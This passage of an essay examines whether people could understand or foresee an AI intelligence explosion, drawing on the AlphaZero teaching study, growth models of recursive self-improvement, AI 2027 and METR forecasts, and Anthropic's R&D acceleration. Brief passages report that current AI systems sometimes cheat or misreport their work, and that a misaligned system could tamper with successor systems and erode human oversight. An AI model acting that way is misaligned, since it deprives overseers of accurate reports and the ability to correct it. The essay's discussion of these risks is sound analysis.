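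The physicist David Deutsch takes the most optimistic position. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. He compares them to general-purpose computers, which, unlike simple pocket calculators, can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, so a superintelligence could have more speed and memory but no thoughts of a fundamentally new kind. People could also use technology to increase their own speed and memory.

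If Deutsch is right, the comparison with goldfish fails, because goldfish are below the threshold and there is no second threshold above people for a machine to cross. But the claim about explanation is a conjecture, unlike the result about computers, which mathematicians have proved. A person can carry out each step of a long calculation without understanding why it works, and a computer that could run any program may have no way to come up with the program it needs.

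Deutsch can point to the many strange ideas that people have mastered, such as quantum mechanics, which would have been no use to their ancestors on the savannah. This impressive record suffers from a selection effect, because people can list only the difficult concepts they have been able to form. For the same reason, McGinn's side will never be able to describe an example of a concept that is closed to everyone.

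Practical limits would remain even if Deutsch were right in principle. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. She could never finish an explanation that needed ten billion unless someone found a shorter one or gave her a faster mind. Most human understanding relies on shorter explanations. For example, a driver can use a car well with a very rough idea of the engine. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence's plans could be shortened without leaving out something that matters.

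### Learning from AlphaZero

Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn ideas from a program that plays better than any of them. One such program is AlphaZero, which never studied human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have. They then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of the game.

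The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for simple patterns that distinguished the plans it chose, then discarded most of them, keeping only those that carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. Patterns also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI program that did not know the concept improved when it learned from examples.

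Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, without a verbal explanation. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Number of puzzles this implies |
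|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The fourth grandmaster's gain of 6 percentage points came from a single puzzle. Together, they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. A rise that large would rarely happen by chance if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, but Schut and colleagues note that difficulty may have varied. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

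The grandmasters may also have learned something simpler than the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a strong player might just start to prefer surprising moves. Bruner and Postman's students similarly got better at identifying trick cards once they knew to expect them. On the other hand, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

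In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke an enemy pawn, then retreated it to a square it could have reached directly. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight there. The detour leaves a weakness near the enemy king that makes a later queen sacrifice possible, though it looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster called the idea clever on seeing it. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

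One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in pieces, without hurrying to win them back. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize other things, such as getting the king to safety, and that more examples might have helped.

Most of the new ideas combined familiar ones in ways that broke the usual rules of human play. The grandmasters already knew about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, just as the students knew about red and about spades, although the chess ideas were combined in far more complicated ways. The study is good evidence that machines can have ideas that experts lack but can learn.

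The study cannot show that people could learn every such idea, because the researchers deliberately removed concepts that they could not teach to another program. If AlphaZero has concepts that human players cannot learn, this procedure would probably have removed them. The pupils were also among the best players in the world. An ordinary player given the same puzzles might have learned nothing, and even the best human experts might be just as unable to learn a superintelligence's ideas.

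### New words for machine concepts

In the AlphaZero study, people learned from examples, which avoided the problem of language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will also need new words, both for human concepts they want to teach machines and for machine concepts they want to learn. Been Kim worked on both papers.

Hewitt and colleagues favor new words for machine concepts mainly because familiar words make people more likely to find what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new label would remind researchers that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs systematically from the human one. They warn that familiar labels can lead to misclassification.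 A researcher who reads "honesty" on a label may stop checking whether the machine's concept covers the cases that people care about.

Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow, because a machine that surpasses people will do things that people do not yet know how to do. Some people think larger models will come to share human concepts automatically, since the overlap has grown as models have improved. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this may hold only while machines are approaching human ability.

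But they concede that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in existing words, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They object that nobody could work with such descriptions, just as conversation would be slow without the word "house". Yet they explain one of their own examples, the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, in a single line of English, as a sense of warmth and cosiness, sometimes with friendship. English speakers could easily learn the idea even though they lacked the word. This part of the argument describes an inconvenience rather than the barrier to understanding that the paper's title suggests.

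Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. One such word was meant to make the model obey requests for long answers. The model never met the length limits in their tests without the word, but met them much more often when the request included it.

The researchers meant another word to make answers more varied. When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, while ten truly random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

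All but one of these experiments taught human concepts to a machine. In the exception, which started from the machine's own judgments, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to mean whatever it scored highly. When asked for extremely "good" answers in this new sense, Gemma gave answers that averaged 3.8 out of 5 on its own scale, compared with 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones. Asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, the model refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. This revealed that Gemma often gave its own refusals the lowest scores, a modest discovery that the researchers explained in ordinary English.

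People can use a word for a machine's concept without understanding the concept. Astronomers speak of dark matter and estimate how much of it a galaxy contains, although nobody knows what it is. Similarly, researchers could name a pattern inside a machine, record when it appears, and learn that it tends to come before deception. Unlike a goldfish, they could then use the pattern as a warning, even without ever grasping what, if anything, it means to the machine.

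### Slow recognition or permanent blindness

The evidence suggests that people who lack a concept for something recognise it slowly and with mistakes, rather than never recognising it. But the conditions that helped people in these experiments might be missing in a singularity. Bruner and Postman's students became quick only after they had seen two or three trick cards, and a singularity might happen only once. The students could also look repeatedly at a card that did not change. Researchers who already knew AlphaZero's answers helped the grandmasters. People watching AI systems have no known answers to learn from, and they already disagree about what the present signs mean.

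Recognising a transition too late can be as bad as not perceiving it at all. Suppose people need three years to recognise what is happening and agree on it. If the transition takes twenty years, they have seventeen left to act. If it takes two, they will understand it a year too late, even though they were capable of understanding all of it.

Some of what a superintelligence would think may be permanently beyond human understanding. Nagel's argument makes that credible, and neither Davidson nor Deutsch rules it out. But to conclude that people can say nothing about the outcome, one would need to show that what they cannot understand includes everything that matters to them. A nine-year-old who cannot explain inflation can still tell that her pocket money buys fewer sweets. Likewise, people might be unable to follow a machine's reasons but still understand that it had cured a disease or cut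 off their food.

Some outcomes may not fit human concepts neatly. Vinge's merged and divided minds are the best example, since people disagree about what would count as survival there. The claim that people lack the necessary concepts is quite plausible for such futures, but much less plausible for extinction, dictatorship or abundance, which people understood long before computers existed.

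## The case that the transition can be foreseen in outline

A forecaster can be right about the outline of an event without knowing its details. In June, nobody knows what the temperature in Moscow will be at noon next 14 January, but people can predict that the month will be cold. Some researchers think a singularity is partly predictable in the same way. They think people can work out something about what a superintelligence would want and how fast it could arrive, though they do not claim to know what it would invent.

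### Three grounds for prediction

Bostrom denies that the orthogonality thesis makes superintelligences unpredictable, and he gives three grounds for predicting what one would do.

One basis for predicting what a machine will do is the competence of its designers. If engineers can give a machine a goal and make it keep that goal, people can predict that the machine will pursue it, and that a more intelligent machine will pursue it more resourcefully. An observer could predict this before the machine existed by finding out who would build it and what they wanted. But present training is not precise enough for this. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, its answers on unrelated subjects changed too.

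People might also be able to predict a superintelligence's motives if it inherited them from a human. Bostrom imagines engineers copying a person's brain in software. The copy might keep that person's motives even after the engineers had made it superintelligent, though he warns that the copying or the later improvements could corrupt those motives. Large language models inherit something from people more loosely, by learning from human writing. But the ability to write like a nurse or a swindler does not clearly show that a model has inherited the motives of either.

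Bostrom's remaining reason is instrumental convergence, which would let people predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal. He thinks such predictions become more reliable as intelligence increases, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the means that serve its goal. But as Tarsney argued, these predictions may be of little use if a machine has many rivals of similar strength.

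The three grounds can support opposite forecasts. Someone who trusts the designers and thinks they mean well will expect a good outcome. Someone who thinks the designers will fail to control the machine's goal can rely only on instrumental convergence, and will expect trouble. To choose between these forecasts, people need to know how engineers will build the machine.

### Limits from physics, energy and factories

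However intelligent a machine is, it needs hardware and energy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several limits that might stop its progress. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars would be nearby, and reaching many others would take a very long time.

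In its paper on three types of intelligence explosion, Forethought estimates how far progress could go before reaching physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Source of progress | Main delay | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 3 months to train a new leading system | 10<sup>13</sup>-fold |
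| Better chips | Many months to refit factories and make enough new chips | A further 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| More chips | Years to build new factories | A further 10<sup>5</sup>-fold, and another 10<sup>9</sup>-fold with all of the sun's energy |

In recent years, a thousandfold increase has brought an improvement about as large as that from GPT-2, which produced mostly incoherent text, to GPT-3, which could write working code. If that relationship held, better software alone would allow about four more such jumps. So the physical limits rule out infinite progress but allow machines far more capable than people.

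The delays may help a forecaster more than the limits do. If better software is enough for an explosion, it could happen within months, and Forethought expects it to start in the United States and to favour whoever owns the chips and algorithms. If an explosion also needs new factories, people will have years to see it coming, and countries with strong industry, such as China, are more likely to play a large part.

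These estimates are very rough, and they rely on current physics, some of which a superintelligence might correct. But the conservation of energy has passed an enormous number of tests, so it is a much safer assumption than any about politics.

### A model of the feedback loop

Within those limits, the speed of progress depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Ord describes a model that economists have adapted for this question. Let *A* be the level of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. Then

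growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>,

where *c* is a constant, λ is the return to research effort, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. When *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>. But the researchers have already used up the easiest ideas, which divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>.

If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes only 87% as long. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.2 and the third about 4.5. Infinitely many doublings take about 7.7 times as long as the first (1 / (1 − 0.87)), so *A* becomes infinite after a little less than four years.

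If λ − β is −0.2, *A* keeps growing, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. When the other version of the model reaches infinity, *A* is about 46 times its original level. A small change in λ or β therefore greatly changes the forecast.

No real process reaches infinity, and nobody who uses these models seems to expect one to. The equation assumes that each improvement speeds up research at once, but someone has to design, train and start up a new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it can never fall below one week, a year has at most 52 generations. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite however large the improvements are. Ord proves that *A* can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period.

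The equation also fails well before software reaches Forethought's physical limit, a 10<sup>13</sup>-fold improvement, or about 43 doublings. With λ − β at 0.2 and a first doubling of six months, the 43rd would take about 13 hours, but training a leading system now takes about three months. Engineers can make some improvements without training a new system from scratch, but probably not enough for a doubling in 13 hours near the physical limit.

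Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human researchers, then speed up as AI systems took over the work and shortened the time between generations. Once that time could not get any shorter, progress would settle at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. This could still be dangerous, because even a tenfold speedup in research would bring a decade of progress every year.

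He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because an explosion depends on returns at levels of *A* that nobody has reached. Research could get easier for two years and then much harder. Past data are evidence about the future, but they count for more if there is also good reason to think the same equation will keep applying.

### Estimates from past research

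*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the balance with a toy example. One AI system writes a research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling requires four papers, the two systems also finish it in two months, and the pace of progress stays the same. If it requires six papers, it takes three months and progress slows down. If it requires only three, it takes a month and a half and progress speeds up.

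Eth and Davidson look at past research by humans to judge which case is closer to reality. They define *r* as the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* stays above 1 once AI systems do the research, progress speeds up. They cite the research group Epoch, whose central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The likely range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

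Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They reach it partly by adding improvements that the efficiency figures leave out, such as new abilities. These additions are plausible but much more speculative than the figures. In the Forethought paper, published the same month, Davidson and two colleagues gave only about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. They put the chance at about 75% if AI also improved chip technology and about 90% if it also took over chip production, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

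Progress could be fast even if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last. Eth and Davidson admit that they will "definitely be wrong in all sorts of small and subtle ways".

A serious objection is that software progress might slow sharply once millions of AI researchers had to share a fixed supply of computing power. Past software improved while researchers were getting more and more computers to test their ideas on, and those extra computers may explain much of the improvement. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of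 GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But as AI systems grow, the smallest informative experiment may grow too, and then more efficient software would not help much.

Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow progress. Suppose machines do 95% of the work instantly and people must do the other 5%. If human researchers spend all their time on that 5%, research can become up to 20 times as fast, but no faster until machines take over those tasks too. This limit rules out endless acceleration, but at that speed, research that now takes a year would take about 18 days.

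The model also leaves out how people might respond. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might tighten the rules whenever progress became alarming and relax them when it slowed, much as they imposed and lifted lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Progress could then stay fairly steady even if λ and β did not balance.

### The forecast of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 a group including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic published the fullest recent forecast of this kind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems are on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Anthropic had reported that the share of its research done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan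 and colleagues also note that today's systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and fail at some problems that experienced researchers can solve.

As AI systems get better at research, companies can use them as a much larger workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. To estimate the size of this workforce, Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They say this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. They also assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, which may be wrong at first.

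Chan and colleagues then use the growth model above, with values of λ and β from a study of past research in three areas of AI. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so software doubles nine times in about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

That calculation assumes nothing else slows progress. In the model, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but the largest training runs can take three months or more. Less than two months after that doubling, the same equation gives infinite progress. The tenfold speed-up therefore comes from the period just before the model breaks down, where it is least reliable.

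The value of λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually assume that it would at most double the pace, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the explosion would still happen in this model, but the tenfold speed-up would take longer, about 23 months.

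The ratio itself matters more, because it determines whether progress speeds up at all. It plays the same role as Eth and Davidson's *r*. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other. At 0.73, with the same β, software would double about three times, rather than nine, in 17 months.

Chan and colleagues list these uncertainties and several more. The estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they may credit software with gains that came from hardware. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a system's initial training, which would make the estimates too low. Nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. New text on the internet may be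 too scarce to support even today's pace after 2028. There is only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much the length of training runs would slow progress. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the group considers an explosion far from certain.

If one does happen, they expect it to bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades earlier, and to increase three kinds of risk:

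- **New dangers could arrive faster than society can respond.** AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each patient.
- **People could lose oversight of AI research.** They would take less part in it and might lose the skill to find faults, while a misaligned system could tamper with the systems that it helped to build.
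- **Checks on power could fail.** A country or company might turn a small lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to stop it.

They have doubts about these effects too. AI systems might surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before they do so in everything else, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, materials and permits. AI could also speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up quickly enough to keep one another in check.

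Most of this is a conditional forecast of the kind that Popper accepted. Chan and colleagues describe what would follow if AI systems automated research and the known obstacles were overcome, and they say which measurements would help show whether that is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. People who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data may not lead them to agree.

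### What people can prepare for

People may not need to settle that dispute to know that they should prepare. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, people should expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even without a software feedback loop. They expect this even if developers soon stop increasing the computing power they use and software efficiency improves more slowly than it does now.

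This forecast does not require λ to be greater than β, so it is less likely to be wrong than a forecast of an explosion. It still requires AI to replace human researchers, and scientific progress to be limited by a shortage of researchers. More researchers would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade could bring much longer healthy lives and great material abundance. They also expect a series of difficult decisions about new weapons, dictatorships that rely on AI, the ownership of resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. People can't know exactly when these decisions will arise, but they can already understand them and so can start working on them.

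MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always wait and leave these problems to later AI systems, such as a superintelligence. Some decisions may come before people have AI systems they can trust to help, and some opportunities may close early. For example, a parliament can ban private armies of robots fairly easily while nobody has one, but once somebody does, even good advice on how to word the ban may not help much.

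### Why details make a forecast less probable

Every detail that someone adds to a forecast gives it another way to be wrong. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first:

P(*X* and *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* given *X*).

The second factor is never more than 1, so adding *Y* makes the forecast less probable unless *Y* was certain to follow. A forecast with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

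People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a general one, because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although relations could also have broken down for many other reasons.

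An outline can be more probable than any of the detailed stories that fit it, because it can come true in many ways. If there were five independent ways for AI to cause a disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 41%, although someone who described any one of them in detail would probably be wrong. The same is true of good outcomes. Showing that a particular story is unlikely therefore does not show that its ending is unlikely.

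A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* can be useful even if events are very unlikely to follow it exactly. Writing one requires explaining how each step leads to the next, and readers can see where the explanation fails. However, readers may come to treat a vivid example as a prediction.

An outline can also be so vague that it is almost certain to be true but useless. "Technology will change a great deal this century" would help nobody decide what to do. A better outline rules out some possibilities. Ord's phases, for instance, imply that AI progress would stop accelerating once developers could no longer shorten the time between generations, even if software was still far from any physical limit.

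## How forecasts have fared and whether the transition would be noticed

People can check a forecast against events if it rules something out. The earliest forecasts of superhuman machines did badly. In the 1965 paper that described an intelligence explosion, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He claimed only a probability above one half, so the miss counts against his reasoning but doesn't prove it unsound.

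Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date, and it is too early to check the second. In the same paper, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, but it is hard to say whether he was wrong, because "means" might refer only to fast enough computers.

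The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists many similar failures. In 1965, for example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The website includes only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters fail.

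For a fairer sample, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, in a 2012 study. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and those that had already failed looked much like the rest. Armstrong (2017), in *Introduction to the Technological Singularity*, calls the experts' record poor and says there are solid theoretical reasons to expect this. One is that people learn to forecast well from quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get it every day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have to wait that long for any.

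This record is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is far away. If people always predict that it will arrive in twenty years, they will eventually be right, even after being wrong for a long time.

### Recent forecasts

Forecasters have lately tended to make the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

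On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was several decades away in 2020. By 2025 it had moved to the early 2030s. Good forecasters change their forecasts in response to new information, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change. A median that moves mostly in one direction for years suggests that the forecasters were slow to take new information into account.

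*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), erred on the fast side, at least at first. It described AI systems that fully automate coding early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. The group later added a note that 2027 was only their most likely single year and that their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he saw about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

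In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. They concluded in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and revised the figure to about 75% in July. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from about August 2027 to December 2028.

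The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged the grades. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Still, publishing numbers that anyone could check was more useful than making another vague prediction of great change.

Their dates have moved a good deal since then:

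| When | What the AI 2027 team forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the most likely year; Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in their earlier models, and superintelligence in 2034 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

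The rows refer to different milestones, so they can't be compared exactly. The December figures come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. In eleven months, the team went from thinking its scenario was years too early to thinking it might be about right.

All these checks concern dates and test scores. Forecasts of life after a singularity have no track record, because no singularity has happened. Success at predicting dates and scores is only weak evidence of skill at predicting what life would be like afterwards. Someone could predict exactly when AI systems would pass a mathematics examination and have no idea whether people would still have any say in government ten years later.

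### How long a task an AI system can do

Many of these forecasts rely on a measure called the time horizon, which METR devised. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours of work, and finds out or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. AI systems then attempt them. METR fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the length of the task, roughly of the form

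P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person would need and *k* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are, so a system with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was just under 12 hours and the 80% horizon was 70 minutes, so *k* is about 0.6. On the fitted curve, the model would succeed at 95% of five-minute tasks and about a third of 40-hour ones. Its horizon therefore depends heavily on how reliable the work has to be.

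METR has too few long tasks to measure the strongest systems well. To find the length at which a system fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks around that length, and it has few very long ones because it is expensive to have experts spend days on each. If only five tasks were long enough, a system that truly succeeds at half of such tasks would still solve at least four of them about 19% of the time, and would look much better than it was. In May 2026 METR said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its present tasks. Its chart once gave early warning, but now shows little more about the strongest systems than that they are beyond the range it can measure.

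The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measure was misleading even before that. He points out that a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so it leaves out much of the mess of real work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, which show systems managing far shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. At OpenAI, he says, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

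His objection is a good one against reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace a person for 12 hours. It less clearly shows that progress is slow everywhere, because the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, and he uses little or no Anthropic data. He says Anthropic has not published data of the same quality.

### Whether AI is already building AI

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen. His company, Anthropic, had been more cautious in August, when its public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and described a higher true figure as plausible.

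METR then sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also said that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

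The main measurement is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

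METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. But METR thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement about causes and is much less secure than the measurement of the acceleration.

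Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a sensible reason, but the public then has to trust a company that was about to sell shares and whose investors would presumably like to hear about rapid progress. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

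Even if METR is right, twice the old pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. In the growth model, an explosion needs each improvement to bring the next one sooner, so the pace has to keep rising. One year of data can't easily show whether it does. Progress could have jumped to 1.9 times its old pace in October 2025 and stayed there, or it could have risen steadily from the old pace and averaged 1.9 times that pace over the year. Total progress would be the same, but in the second case the pace would have reached 2.8 times the old one by the end of the year. Over the next six months, the first case would bring just under a year's worth of progress at the old pace, while the second would bring more than a year and a half's worth if the pace kept rising at the same rate.

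### What the staff report

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people's judgement of them may not have. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its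 questions were framed.

The amount of code engineers write is an unreliable measure of their productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

A twelvefold gain for staff could still mean only a twofold gain in progress. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). The important question would then be how long the other half stays hard to automate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks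 from the published report.

### How forecasters reacted

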